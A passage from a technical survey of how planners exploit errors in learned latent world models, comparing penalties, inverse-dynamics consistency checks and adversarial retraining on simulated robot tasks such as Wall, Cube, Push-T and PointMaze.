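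When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as a dynamics model and searched over it with MPPI, the agent performed no better than a random one. They conclude that Diffuser's benefit comes from combining the model with its own planning method rather than from more accurate prediction. A network that generates good trajectories can evidently still be a poor model for a separate optimizer to search over.

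This makes planning slower because every new plan needs many denoising steps. Janner and colleagues speed it up by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising it again. On one walking task, using a tenth of the steps reduced performance only slightly.

*Model Based Planning with Energy Based Models* (2019), a forerunner of planning by sampling, uses an energy network as the dynamics model itself.

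### LEAP: a check on the decoded end state

The methods so far mostly work on states with a few physical variables. Pham and Bera work with the latent states of the released LeWM models, and their planner, Latent Energy Action Planning (LEAP), is the strongest recent result for a gradient planner of this kind. They train a small decoder $h$ that reads $n$ physical quantities, such as positions, from a latent state, and add a second goal term to the predicted cost:

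$$J(a) = \big\|\hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}}\big\|_2^2 + \frac{\beta}{2n} \sum_{t=H}^{H+1} \big\| h(\hat z_t) - y_{\text{goal}} \big\|_2^2, \qquad \beta = 10$$

$y_{\text{goal}}$ contains the same quantities for the goal. The term covers the last two predicted states, so a plan that only passes through the goal at the final step is still penalized.

The second term addresses feature mismatch and doesn't measure unfamiliarity. Pham and Bera state that neither term forces the rollout to stay within the recorded data. Other parts of LEAP do more to keep it there. A separate network, trained on recorded expert actions, proposes the starting plan. The search is limited to ten iterations of L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the cost from successive gradients. LEAP then clips the actions to the permitted range.

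Over 100 trials per task, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of cases, against 77.5% for CEM with the same models.

| Task | CEM | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 88% | 90% |
| Cube | 62% | 100% |
| Reacher | 75% | 89% |
| TwoRoom | 85% | 100% |

In an ablation with 50 trials per task, Pham and Bera removed parts of the cost. CEM reached 77.0%, LEAP without the decoded term 91.0%, and full LEAP 96.5%. So the decoded term added 5.5 of the 19.5 points, and the other 14 came from the learned starting plan, the gradient solver and the clipping. Because CEM received no learned starting plan, the comparison cannot separate the effect of that plan from the solver's. The decoded term alone, without the latent distance, reached only 52.0%.

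Pham and Bera also report that LEAP's chosen plans have a decoded error 6.7% lower on average than plans chosen without the decoded term. But the planner minimizes this error, so a lower value is expected and doesn't show that the real end state is closer to the goal. The planner could exploit errors in the decoder as it exploits errors in the model.

A longer search seems to hurt here as well. Success was 94.0%, 96.5% and 91.0% with 5, 10 and 20 iterations of L-BFGS, and 88%, 92% and 78% on Reacher alone. With fifty trials per task, the drop from 10 to 20 iterations could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the search begins to exploit errors. LEAP also needs the goal's physical quantities as numbers, which a robot with only a camera image of its goal doesn't have.

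Other recent work returns to measuring how familiar the actions are. *LePlanner* (2026) fits a mixture of normal distributions to recorded blocks of actions, given the latent states in which they occurred, and scores a new block by its negative log density under this mixture. The penalty is zero for any block that scores no worse than the 95th percentile of real ones, so it discourages unusual blocks without pulling the planner towards the most typical action. *Rethinking Actions* (2026) uses a prior that depends on the latent state and the actions the agent has just executed, and treats the coming actions as a process in which neighbouring steps have similar values. This addresses the twitching that makes independent random samples so unlike a walking robot's behaviour. Liu and colleagues mention two more methods, PRISM, which adds a normal prior to MPPI, and one that keeps CEM near the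 data when each sampled action represents a longer stretch of movement.

### The price of a penalty

Every penalty has a weight, and the right value varies widely. Boney and colleagues used 0.001 for Cartpole, 0.01 for the two robot arms, about 0.04 for Ant and 1 to 2 for Half-cheetah. Half-cheetah and Ant both reward forward speed, yet their weights differ by a factor of more than 30. With the energy penalty, Boney, Kannala and Ilin found that the most sensitive settings were the weight, the noise scale and the length of training. A network trained too long on a small dataset overfits, so they shortened its training as the data grew. In LEAP, the effect of the weight isn't monotonic. Average success was 91.0% at a weight of 0, 93.5% at 0.1, 88.5% at 1, 89.0% at 3 and 96.5% at 10. The dip at 1 and 3 came mostly from Reacher, where success dropped to 68%.

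Choosing the penalty weight requires executing plans and comparing the outcomes, as with early stopping, because the right weight can't be determined from the predicted cost or the penalty. This is easy in a simulator but much harder on a robot, and a weight tuned for one task may fail on another.

The loss of exploration matters mainly to an agent that goes on collecting data. Many latent world models learn once, from fixed recordings, so they gain nothing from exploration. Even then, a penalty can rule out good plans that are missing from the recordings, but the planner can still combine parts of different recorded trajectories. Suh and colleagues recorded paths across a square from bottom left to top right and from top left to bottom right. Their planner then went from bottom left to bottom right, a route absent from the data, by switching paths where the two cross. Diffuser combined recorded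 paths in the same way.

The hardest problem to remove is that the penalty is itself learned and is evaluated on the model's own predictions. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the agent passes through a wall and reaches the goal. The goal is a real state, so the predicted end of the plan lies close to the recorded data, and a penalty based only on predicted states will be small. Tian and colleagues found that novelty scores of this sort hardly separate adversarial from genuine plans on latent world models. A penalty on whole transitions uses more information and can detect that the planned action doesn't normally produce the predicted change. But it still has to learn a density over thousands of features when the latent state is as large as DINO-WM's, and the successes of Boney and colleagues came from systems with at most 119 state and action variables.

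## Checking a plan against its own predicted states

A penalty on unfamiliar plans has to judge a plan mostly by states that the model predicted. Tian and colleagues found that those states reveal little about whether a plan will work. They took problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and examined its later plans, each of which either still worked or had turned adversarial. They measured how well several warning scores separated the two groups using the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score rates a random adversarial plan as more suspicious than a random working one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

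| Score | Computed from | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | predicted states | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training state | predicted states | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | predicted states | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | actions | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

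The scores do badly because the planner has already optimized the evidence they use. Throughout the search, it adjusts the actions to make the last predicted state resemble a real goal. On Wall, the last predicted state was as close to the training data as a real frame is for all but one adversarial plan, and on Cube this held for 95% of them. The planned actions are slightly more informative on Wall, where adversarial plans contain out-of-range actions, but mostly not on Cube.

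The figure for the predicted cost is 0.51 because a low predicted cost isn't a sign of failure. Each failed plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful plan it replaced, but the predicted cost also keeps falling for plans that go on working.

Scores computed after execution do much better. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, studied world action models, which generate a robot's actions and the future observations together. They compared each predicted observation with the real one that followed, and the agreement between the two predicted whether an episode succeeded with an AUC of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for another. Those figures cover only tasks where agreement was higher on average in successful episodes. On some other tasks, such as turning on a tap, agreement was higher in failed episodes, because the robot had stalled and a nearly static scene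 is easy to predict. A planner would also have to execute every candidate to use this score.

### Reading the actions back

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan can be checked against its own actions, each of which should match the change of state that the model predicts for it. An inverse-dynamics network $q$, trained on recorded transitions, infers the action between two successive latent states. The planner applies $q$ to the predicted transitions and adds the mismatch between the inferred and planned actions to the cost.

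The network has an easier task than the detection scores, which have to identify bad plans on any problem. A planner only ranks candidates for the problem at hand, so the penalty helps if it tends to be larger for the adversarial ones. Inferring an action of a few numbers also looks easier than predicting a whole latent state, and *World Action Verifier* (2026) uses this asymmetry between forward and inverse prediction to improve world models.

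Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026), in *ACID*, built this check into CEM. They average the squared mismatch over the plan and weight it:

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| a_t - q(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) \big\|_2^2, \qquad J(a) = \hat c(a) + w\, r(a), \qquad w = \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates of one CEM iteration. CEM only ranks candidates, so a term's influence depends on how much it varies between them. With this weight, the penalty's standard deviation is $\beta$ times that of the predicted cost in every iteration. A fixed weight can't ensure this, because the ratio of the unweighted standard deviations differs between models and tasks and, with some models, changes by up to a factor of ten within a search.

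In the two-step example, the agent moves 2 units per unit of action, but the model predicts 1. A network trained on real transitions learns to infer each action by dividing the movement by 2. Without the penalty, the planner chooses two actions of 5. The model then predicts two movements of 5, from which the network infers actions of 2.5. With the penalty, and with both actions equal to $a$, the planner minimizes $(2a-10)^2 + w\,(a/2)^2$, which gives $a = 40/(8 + w/2)$.

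| Weight $w$ | Each planned action | Action the network infers | Predicted end | Real end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 16.00 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 1.38 | 2.76 |

At a weight of 16, the agent reaches the goal at 10, although the model predicts that it stops halfway. This model is wrong about actions of every size, so even the right plan has a mismatch, and the penalty discourages large actions. Only weights between about 13 and 20 bring the agent within 1 unit of the goal. If a model errs only in some places, a good plan can avoid them and have almost no mismatch, so the weight matters less.

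The check can also miss an error completely. In the corridor example, the model predicts that plan A takes the agent through the wall. Such actions would produce that movement in open space, so a network that has learned to infer actions from movement finds no mismatch. A match shows that the action normally causes such a movement, but here the wall prevents it. *ACID*'s claim that the mismatch vanishes exactly when the model predicts what the action really produces is therefore too strong. The check would catch plan A only if the predicted movement past the wall were larger than the actions explain.

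### What ACID achieved

Seo and colleagues kept each world model and its CEM planner fixed and changed only the cost. They tested LeWM and PLDM. Like LeWM, PLDM learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels, but it uses several loss terms to prevent collapse. The agent replanned during each episode. The figures are success rates.

| Task | LeWM, predicted cost only | LeWM with ACID | PLDM, predicted cost only | PLDM with ACID |
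|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 70% | 74% | 58% | 68% |
| Reacher | 76% | 88% | 76% | 90% |
| Push-T | 96% | 100% | 72% | 76% |

With DINO-WM, a simulated robot arm pushed a rope or a heap of about a hundred grains into a target shape. The average distance between the achieved and desired shapes fell from 1.38 to 0.56 for the rope and from 0.49 to 0.30 for the grains. Each average covers only ten test cases. On a fourth model, which generates video for navigation, the error of the planned path fell by just 2.3%.

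All six success rates in the table went up, which is unlikely to be luck, but the size of the gains is uncertain. Every rate is an even number, which is consistent with 50 episodes per task. If so, a gain of 4 points is two episodes. On Reacher, LeWM gained the same 12 points at $\beta = 0.005$ as at 0.07. At 0.005, the penalty varies 200 times less than the predicted cost and should hardly change which candidates survive, so part of that gain may be chance.

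The network takes 9% to 39% as long to run as the world model, depending on the model. But with the penalty, the planner needs fewer sampled plans. LeWM solved 82% of the Reacher problems with 30 plans per iteration and the penalty, compared with 76% with the full 300 plans and no penalty.

Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, applied a similar check to a world action model. The model proposed four action sequences, each paired with an imagined future, and the robot executed the sequence that best matched its imagined motion. Over 50 simulated episodes, successes rose from three (6%) to eight (16%). Choosing by predicted task progress gave 20%, and combining both criteria with a test of whether the actions were physically plausible gave 24%. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the actions and imagined motion in a rollout can agree even if the imagined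 future differs from what happens.

### Five actions, one sum

ACID assumes that two successive states determine the action between them. But DINO-WM and LeWM usually predict one state per block of five actions, and many blocks lead from one state to the same next state. An agent that moves 5 units in one step and then rests for four ends in the same place as one that moves 1 unit in each of five steps. If actions add up, the two states determine only the sum of the five actions.

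Tian and colleagues confirmed this on TwoRoom. A small network given only the two states predicted the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 on held-out data. When it had to predict each action separately, $R^2$ was −0.04, no better than always predicting the average action. A network with over twenty times the parameters and three times the training improved this by at most 0.02, because the missing information isn't in its input.

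The mismatch over a block splits exactly into a part that the two states can explain and a part that they cannot. Let the block be $a = (a_1,\dots,a_k)$ with $k=5$, let $\tilde a$ be the actions that a network infers, and let $s(\cdot)$ be the sum of a block. Write each action as the block's mean plus a deviation $a_i^\perp$. The deviations add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|\tilde a_i - a_i\|^2 = \frac{1}{k}\,\big\|s(\tilde a) - s(a)\big\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|\tilde a_i^\perp - a_i^\perp\big\|^2$$

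The first term compares the sums, and the second compares how the actions are distributed within the block. No network can make the second term small for a genuine block whose actions are unevenly distributed. Suppose the predicted states support a sum of 5, and the best guess for such a block is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

| Planned block | Sum | Mismatch per action, added up | Squared mismatch of the sums |
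|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1, 0, 2) | 5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| (1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4) | 7 | 0.8 | 4 |

The first block's actions agree with its predicted states, but the second block's actions command more movement than its predicted states show. A penalty on single actions favours the second block, by 0.8 to 4.0. Comparing only the summed actions ranks the two blocks correctly.

Tian and colleagues call their version the round-trip check. Their network $q$ has two hidden layers and infers the sum of each block:

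$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\| q(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\|_2^2, \qquad J(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a)$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th block of the plan. The weight follows ACID, and $\beta$ is the only setting to tune. Its value was chosen from 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 on about 50 separate problems for each task.

Let $a^{\text{adv}}$ be the best adversarial plan and $a^{\text{gen}}$ the best genuine one, and suppose the model wrongly rates the adversarial plan better. The penalized planner chooses the genuine plan if

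$$\beta\,\frac{r(a^{\text{adv}}) - r(a^{\text{gen}})}{\sigma(r)} \;>\; \frac{\hat c(a^{\text{gen}}) - \hat c(a^{\text{adv}})}{\sigma(\hat c)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the genuine plan wins only if the adversarial plan's advantage in predicted cost is smaller than its disadvantage in consistency, both measured in standard deviations. The genuine plan can win even if it doesn't fully match its own predicted states, as the plan that reached the goal did in the two-step example. But if the adversarial plan matches its predicted states as well as the genuine plan does, no value of $\beta$ will make the genuine plan win.

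### What the round-trip check repaired

The check improved CEM most on Wall, where CEM had lost half of its solved problems by the final iteration. In the table, "per-action" refers to ACID's target with the same network and data as the round-trip check, at the weights Seo and colleagues published.

| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, CEM | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| One plan, per-action check | 64% | 71% | 78% |
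| One plan, round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Replanning, CEM | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| Replanning, per-action check | 76% | 75% | 83% |
| Replanning, round-trip check | 89% | 81% | 87% |

The gains with a single plan on Wall and Cube are far larger than chance would produce, as is the gain on Cube with replanning. On Wall, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. The check added 0.2% to planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube, and its network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube. With replanning, the Wall agent does almost as well without the check, but the check still raised the share of problems that the first plan solved from 54% to 66%.

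The per-action check raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 64% with a single plan but lowered it from 88% to 76% with replanning. The published weights might put the per-action check at a disadvantage, so Tian and colleagues also ran both checks at $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, executing a single plan. The round-trip check did better on all three tasks at both weights. Doubling the weight lowered the per-action check's success rate on Wall by 12 points, which fits the argument that part of its penalty falls on good plans.

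The check also made the ranking of candidates on Wall more reliable. At iteration 20, 80% of a difference in predicted cost between candidates remained in their true costs, compared with 44% without the check.

The check reached 76% on Wall and the model retrained on corrected position labels reached 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Tian and colleagues also tested an ensemble, which did worse, at 61%. They retrained four more predictors and penalized plans on which these and the released one disagreed, with the same normalization as the check. All five predictors presumably learned from the same faulty recordings, so they probably share much of the error and agree on plans that exploit it, much as the ensemble agreed about the pit that Suh and colleagues placed in their planner's path.

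Stopping CEM early also does worse than using the check on Wall and Cube, even at the iteration that proves best in hindsight. But with the check, success on Wall still fell from 76% to 65% when the search ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, so the planner may still find errors that the check misses, though more slowly than without the check.

The check helped MPPI more than CEM in some settings. On Wall with JEPA-WM, it raised MPPI's success from 56% to 94% and CEM's from 71% to 75%. Without the check, MPPI's mean plans had solved 87% of these problems at some iteration, so the check must have steered the search to plans that MPPI alone never found, as well as keeping the planner from losing solutions. MPPI also improved from 24% to 55% on Wall with DINO-WM and from 62% to 72% on Cube with LeWM. The weakest result among the planners that needed repair was on Reacher, where CEM loses 47%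 of the problems it had solved and the check raised success only from 37% to 41%.

Reacher probably resists because its actions are torques on two joints. A torque applied early in a block has more time to move the arm than the same torque applied at the end, so the final state depends on the order of the actions as well as their sum. ACID's per-action target gained 12 points with LeWM on Reacher, but that test used replanning and a different protocol, so comparing the two results doesn't show which target is better there.

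Planners that seldom gave up a solution had little to gain:

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
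| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

None of these planners improved significantly, and five of the six scores fell, one by 15 points. Tian and colleagues recommend not adding the check to such planners. Across all fourteen settings they tried, the gain from the check rose with the adversarial rate (rank correlation 0.85). Measuring that rate first, which requires executing plans on about 50 problems, therefore shows where the check is worth adding.

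All these numbers, including those for the competing methods, come from experiments in one recent preprint. The tasks are simulated, and the largest gains are on Wall, an easy navigation task. On DINO-WM's version of Wall, the error the check had to correct was also unusually broad and regular.

### Could a gradient planner fool the network?

Tian and colleagues tested the round-trip check only with CEM and MPPI. Seo and colleagues tested their cost only with CEM, but state that it also works with gradient planners because it changes only how the planner scores a plan. What follows is therefore reasoning rather than a measured result.

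The first obstacle is practical, because the weight depends on the spread of the two terms over a set of candidates, and a gradient planner that improves a single plan has no such set. It would need either a fixed weight, which did worse than the adaptive one in most of Seo and colleagues' comparisons, or a batch of plans to improve in parallel.

The more serious obstacle is that $q$ is a network trained on recorded data. A gradient planner backpropagates through $q$ as well as the world model, so it can reduce the mismatch either by choosing actions that really produce the predicted movement or by pushing the predictions toward states from which $q$ infers the planned actions. Detectors of adversarial images have the same weakness, and Tian and colleagues note that attacks designed against these detectors can bypass them.

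The two-step example shows how little fooling the check could add to the predicted cost. Suppose the latent state has $n$ extra features that never changed in the recordings, so the data don't constrain how $q$ responds to them. Suppose also that $q$ adds 0.5 to the inferred action for each unit of change in any of these features, and that a quirk of the world model lets the planner shift them. With both actions at 5, $q$ infers 2.5 per step, so the planner has to make it infer 2.5 more. It can do this by moving every extra feature by $5/n$ per step. After two steps each feature is $10/n$ away from its value in the goal, which adds $n\,(10/n)^2 = 100/n$ to the predicted cost.

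With one such feature, the deception has a cost of 100, so the planner does better with the honest plan, whose total cost at $w = 16$ is 50. With 1,000 features, the deception has a cost of only 0.1, and the planner overshoots the goal by 10 units with a perfect score on the check. A sampling planner would rarely find the combined movement of so many features, but the gradient points directly along it.

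Real planners have less freedom than this, because a plan of 25 two-dimensional actions has only 50 coordinates to control all the features. The round-trip check compares ten of them, the sums of the five blocks, with the network's estimates. The other 40 change how the actions are distributed within the blocks, which the check deliberately leaves free. Experiments are needed to show how far a world model's predictions respond to these 40 in ways that no real transition would.

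The closest test of this is in *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained one inverse network to infer actions from real transitions and another to infer them from predicted ones, then tested each on both kinds. When LeWM-style world models were trained to make actions easy to infer from their predicted states, the rule for inferring them failed on real transitions. On Push-T, this training cut the error of inferring actions from predicted states from 0.17 to 0.01, but the error on real states barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.17. The predictor takes the action as an input, so its output can carry information about the action that is unrelated to the action's effect.

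An inverse network for checking plans should therefore learn from real transitions, as ACID's and the round-trip check's do. *FICReg*, which uses an inverse network to train the world model, also trains that network on real transitions. It freezes the network's weights when scoring the predictor, because training the network jointly with the encoder could produce a shortcut between the two. In Chen and colleagues' standard LeWM models, an inverse network trained on real transitions was almost as accurate on predicted ones. But they tested it on recorded actions, whereas a gradient planner would search for cases where the network fails.

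One defence is to treat the network's output as a constant during backpropagation. The penalty then pulls each planned action towards the inferred one, but gives the planner no gradient for changing the inference. In the two-step example, the planner still finds the right plan, with a penalty weight of 8 instead of 16, and has no reason to shift the extra features because doing so only raises the predicted cost. The network can still be wrong about states that the planner reaches for other reasons, and it would detect no more than before in front of the corridor's wall.

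## Retraining the model so that its gradients can be trusted

Several groups have changed how the world model learns, rather than using penalties and consistency checks to try to steer the planner around the model's mistakes. Ordinary training fits the model's output at the recorded states and actions but hardly constrains its gradients between them. An obvious fix is to train on inputs near the recorded ones as well, which requires choosing those inputs and the outcome the model should learn for each.

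### Noise on the actions

Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017) tried this early on in *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, for a problem that seems badly suited to gradient descent. Their agent chose among a few discrete actions, such as moving north, south, east or west, which the network receives as one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. Gradient descent changes these numbers continuously and can end at a vector that corresponds to no action.

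The method changes both the planner and the model's training. The planner optimizes unconstrained numbers and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive shares adding up to 1. During training, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is added to each recorded action, but the recorded outcome remains the target.

Their smallest demonstration has one action, which is either −1 or +1 in the data. The reward is $s^3$ for +1 and $-s^3$ for −1, where $s$ is the state. A network trained without noise learned both rewards correctly, but its predicted cost had false dips and bumps between the two actions. With noise, the cost fell smoothly from the worse action to the better one. One can work out what noisy training aims at. For a noisy action $\tilde a$, the best prediction is the average of the two rewards, weighted by how likely each action is to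 have produced $\tilde a$:

$$\hat r(s,\tilde a) = s^3 \tanh\!\big(\tilde a/\sigma^2\big)$$

This function has no false minima between −1 and +1. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the prediction at $\tilde a = 0.1$ is already 92% of the reward for +1.

The main test used a grid of squares with obstacles, on maps the model had not seen in training. The model learned from 10,000 episodes of random moves, and the planner searched 10 steps ahead on the small maps and 15 on the large ones. Each success rate is an average over 500 trials.

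| Map | Model trained with noise | Model trained without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 94.0% | 25.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 66.4% | 7.8% |

Most of the optimized action vectors were close to one-hot when the model was trained with noise. Without noise, they resembled nothing in the training data, and the model greatly overestimated their reward, a failure Henaff and colleagues compared to adversarial images. Both models had also been trained to predict from their own earlier predictions, so training on imperfect states did not stop the optimizer from exploiting the model's errors.

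They also built a task that mixes continuous and discrete actions. A spaceship fires its thrusters by a continuous amount and emits one of three coloured signals when it touches a waypoint of that colour. The planner's average reward per episode was 11.1, compared with −19.2 for a learner without a world model and −62.7 for random actions. They report no spaceship run without noise, so the evidence that noise helps comes from the grid tasks.

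Noise works because it makes a wrong slope expensive. If the model is roughly linear over the range of the noise $\nu$, the training loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu \big\| f_\theta(z_t, a_t+\nu) - z_{t+1} \big\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \big\| f_\theta(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1}\big\|_2^2 + \sigma^2 \|B_t\|_F^2$$

where $\|B_t\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the action Jacobian. In the example of a direction that the recordings barely vary, a spurious slope of 1 added only 0.0001 to the average squared error. Noise of 0.25 raises that to about 0.06.

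Discrete actions suit this kind of retraining. No real action lies between north and east, so the model can learn that a slightly altered "north" has the same outcome as "north" without becoming less accurate on real actions. With continuous actions, such as a robot's joint torques or a pusher's movement, the slightly altered action is also a real action and can have a different outcome.

### Running the planner's plans in a simulator

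Agrawal and colleagues proposed two ways to further train an already trained model for continuous actions. One, Online World Modeling, uses a simulator to find the real outcomes of the gradient planner's plans, trains the model on them, and then plans again with the updated model. This is the method that left the gap on PointMaze unchanged.

This resembles DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert corrects a policy in the situations the policy reaches. Here the simulator is the expert. It is also the main computational burden, because simulating 25 steps took 0.7 to 4.5 seconds, depending on the task, compared with 0.03 seconds for the world model. Without a simulator, a robot would have to execute the faulty plans itself.

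### Training on worst-case inputs

Their other method, Adversarial World Modeling, needs only the recordings. For each recorded transition it looks for the small change to the latent state and the action that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the original outcome anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\; \max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty \le \epsilon_z,\; \|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a} \big\| f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\, a_t+\delta_a) - z_{t+1} \big\|_2^2 \right]$$

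The limits $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ apply to each component separately. Solving the inner maximization exactly would be far too slow, so Agrawal and colleagues approximate it with a single step based on the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues:

1. Draw each component of $\delta$ at random between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the prediction error with respect to $\delta$.
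3. Move every component by $1.25\,\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the result to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

The step is long enough that every component ends on the side the gradient points toward, and about 63% end exactly at the limit. A multi-step attack improved planning by a similar amount but took much longer.

DINO-WM receives the camera image as features, along with vectors that encode the agent's own position and its action. The perturbations apply to these encoded inputs:

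| Task | Image features | Encoded position | Encoded action | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Wall | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Push-T | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

This retraining adds the assumption that the outcome changes little close to the recorded data, which flattens narrow errors whose slope a gradient planner would otherwise follow. It adds no new information about the environment, because every target is a recorded state that was already in the model's training data.

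This retraining does not limit the model's error far from the recorded inputs. The bound that guarantees a good plan depends on the largest error over all the plans the search can reach, but the inner maximization covers only a small box around each recorded input. A planner that takes a hundred steps can quickly leave that box.

### Gradient planning before and after

Agrawal and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2025 and have since revised it. The revised version gives these success rates with replanning, where the gradient planner uses Adam:

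| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, adversarially retrained model | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Push-T | 76% | 92% | 92% |

The first version had slightly different figures for PointMaze (94% after retraining and 90% for CEM) and Wall (94% after retraining). All the rates are even numbers, which would fit 50 episodes per task. If so, the gain from retraining is 15 episodes on PointMaze and 8 each on Wall and Push-T, while the gradient planner's lead over CEM on PointMaze is only 3 episodes. Gradient planning has clearly caught up with CEM on these tasks, in about a tenth of the time. It is doubtful that it has overtaken CEM, because retraining helps CEM as well. In the first version, CEM on the retrained model solved 98% on PointMaze, 94% on Wall and 92% on Push-T, matching or slightly beating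 the gradient planner.

Replanning hides failed plans, so the results for a single plan, executed without correction, are more informative about exploitation. They come from the first version:

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online retraining | After adversarial retraining | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 24% | 14% | 70% | 90% |
| Wall | 10% | 18% | 34% | 32% |
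| Push-T | 54% | 52% | 82% | 78% |

Agrawal and colleagues measured 32% for CEM on Wall and could not reproduce the 74% that Zhou and colleagues had reported, so the first version's table lists the 74% instead.

Adversarial retraining nearly tripled the success rate of single gradient-based plans on PointMaze, but these plans still fail more often than CEM's. Much of the 98% success rate with replanning therefore depends on the agent being able to correct itself.

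On the rope and grain tasks that Seo and colleagues used to test ACID, adversarial retraining reduced the gradient planner's final distance to the desired shape from 1.73 to 0.93 for the rope and from 0.30 to 0.24 for the grains. With CEM, the distance fell from 0.93 to 0.82 for the rope but rose from 0.22 to 0.28 for the grains. When the goal was 50 steps away instead of 25, retraining raised success from 16% to 26% on Push-T and from 70% to 88% on PointMaze.

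The optimizer and the starting plan still matter after retraining. With replanning and plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the retrained model solved 14% of the Wall problems, compared with 12% before retraining. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a small network to propose a first plan from the start and the goal. For single Adam plans on the retrained model, this raised success on Push-T from 82% to 90%. With replanning, it lowered success on PointMaze from 94% to 56% and on Wall from 94% to 48%. This is surprising because LEAP's learned starting plan seemed to account for part of its success. The PointMaze recordings come from random behaviour, so a network that learns the average action for a given start and goal may propose plans with no clear direction.

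A smoother cost could raise success by keeping the planner from getting stuck, so higher success doesn't prove that the planner exploits the model less. On Push-T, the predicted cost plotted over a plane of plans has a broader and smoother basin after adversarial retraining. Only three plans define that plane, so the plot shows little about the other directions in which a planner can move.

The first version also compared the model's one-step error on recorded trajectories with its error on planned ones. On Push-T, the original model did worse on the planned trajectories, but after either kind of retraining it did worse on the recorded ones. However, that version reports only the difference between the two errors, which could also have reversed because retraining made the model worse on recorded trajectories, a plausible effect of training on distorted inputs.

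### Whether missing data is the cause

The two versions differ most on online retraining. In the first, Agrawal and colleagues concluded that it was one of two methods that substantially improve gradient planning. In the revision, they report it as a negative result and infer from it that poor data coverage is not the main cause of adversarial plans.

The first version's results were already mixed. With replanning, online retraining raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88%, and from 70% to 96% for goals 50 steps away, where it beat adversarial retraining. But it lowered the success of single plans from 24% to 14%. The revised judgement fits the single-plan results, which are closer to what the gap measures.

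What we can infer about the cause of this failure depends on what kind of error the model has. The two-step example has one broad error, which executing a single plan would reveal. If a similar error had caused the gap on PointMaze, online retraining should have closed it quickly.

Many small, unrelated errors would behave differently. Suppose every gradient search passes near ten places where the model wrongly predicts success, and any one that retraining has not yet corrected is enough to make the planner fail.

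| Share of false successes corrected | Searches that avoid them all |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

After half of the errors are gone, the planner still fails just as often and the gap looks unchanged. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that more data doesn't help, although enough data would solve the problem. In the first version, online retraining on PointMaze used 500 planned trajectories, compared with 2,000 in the original recordings. Plotting the gap against the number of retraining rounds would be a better test than a single comparison.

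The retraining may also have harmed the model. In the algorithm as written in the first version, the model trains only on the planner's trajectories, not on a mixture with the original recordings. Success for single CEM plans on PointMaze fell from 90% to 62%, possibly because the model forgot some of what it had learned about ordinary behaviour. Such forgetting would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to coverage.

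On Wall, the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Single CEM plans succeeded in 32% of cases with the original model, 54% after online retraining and 30% after adversarial retraining. Online retraining takes its targets from the simulator, so it may have replaced some of the wrongly scaled positions in the Wall recordings with correct ones, whereas adversarial retraining trains the model on the wrong ones again. Agrawal and colleagues do not discuss this explanation. The difference between 32% and 54% would be 11 episodes out of 50.

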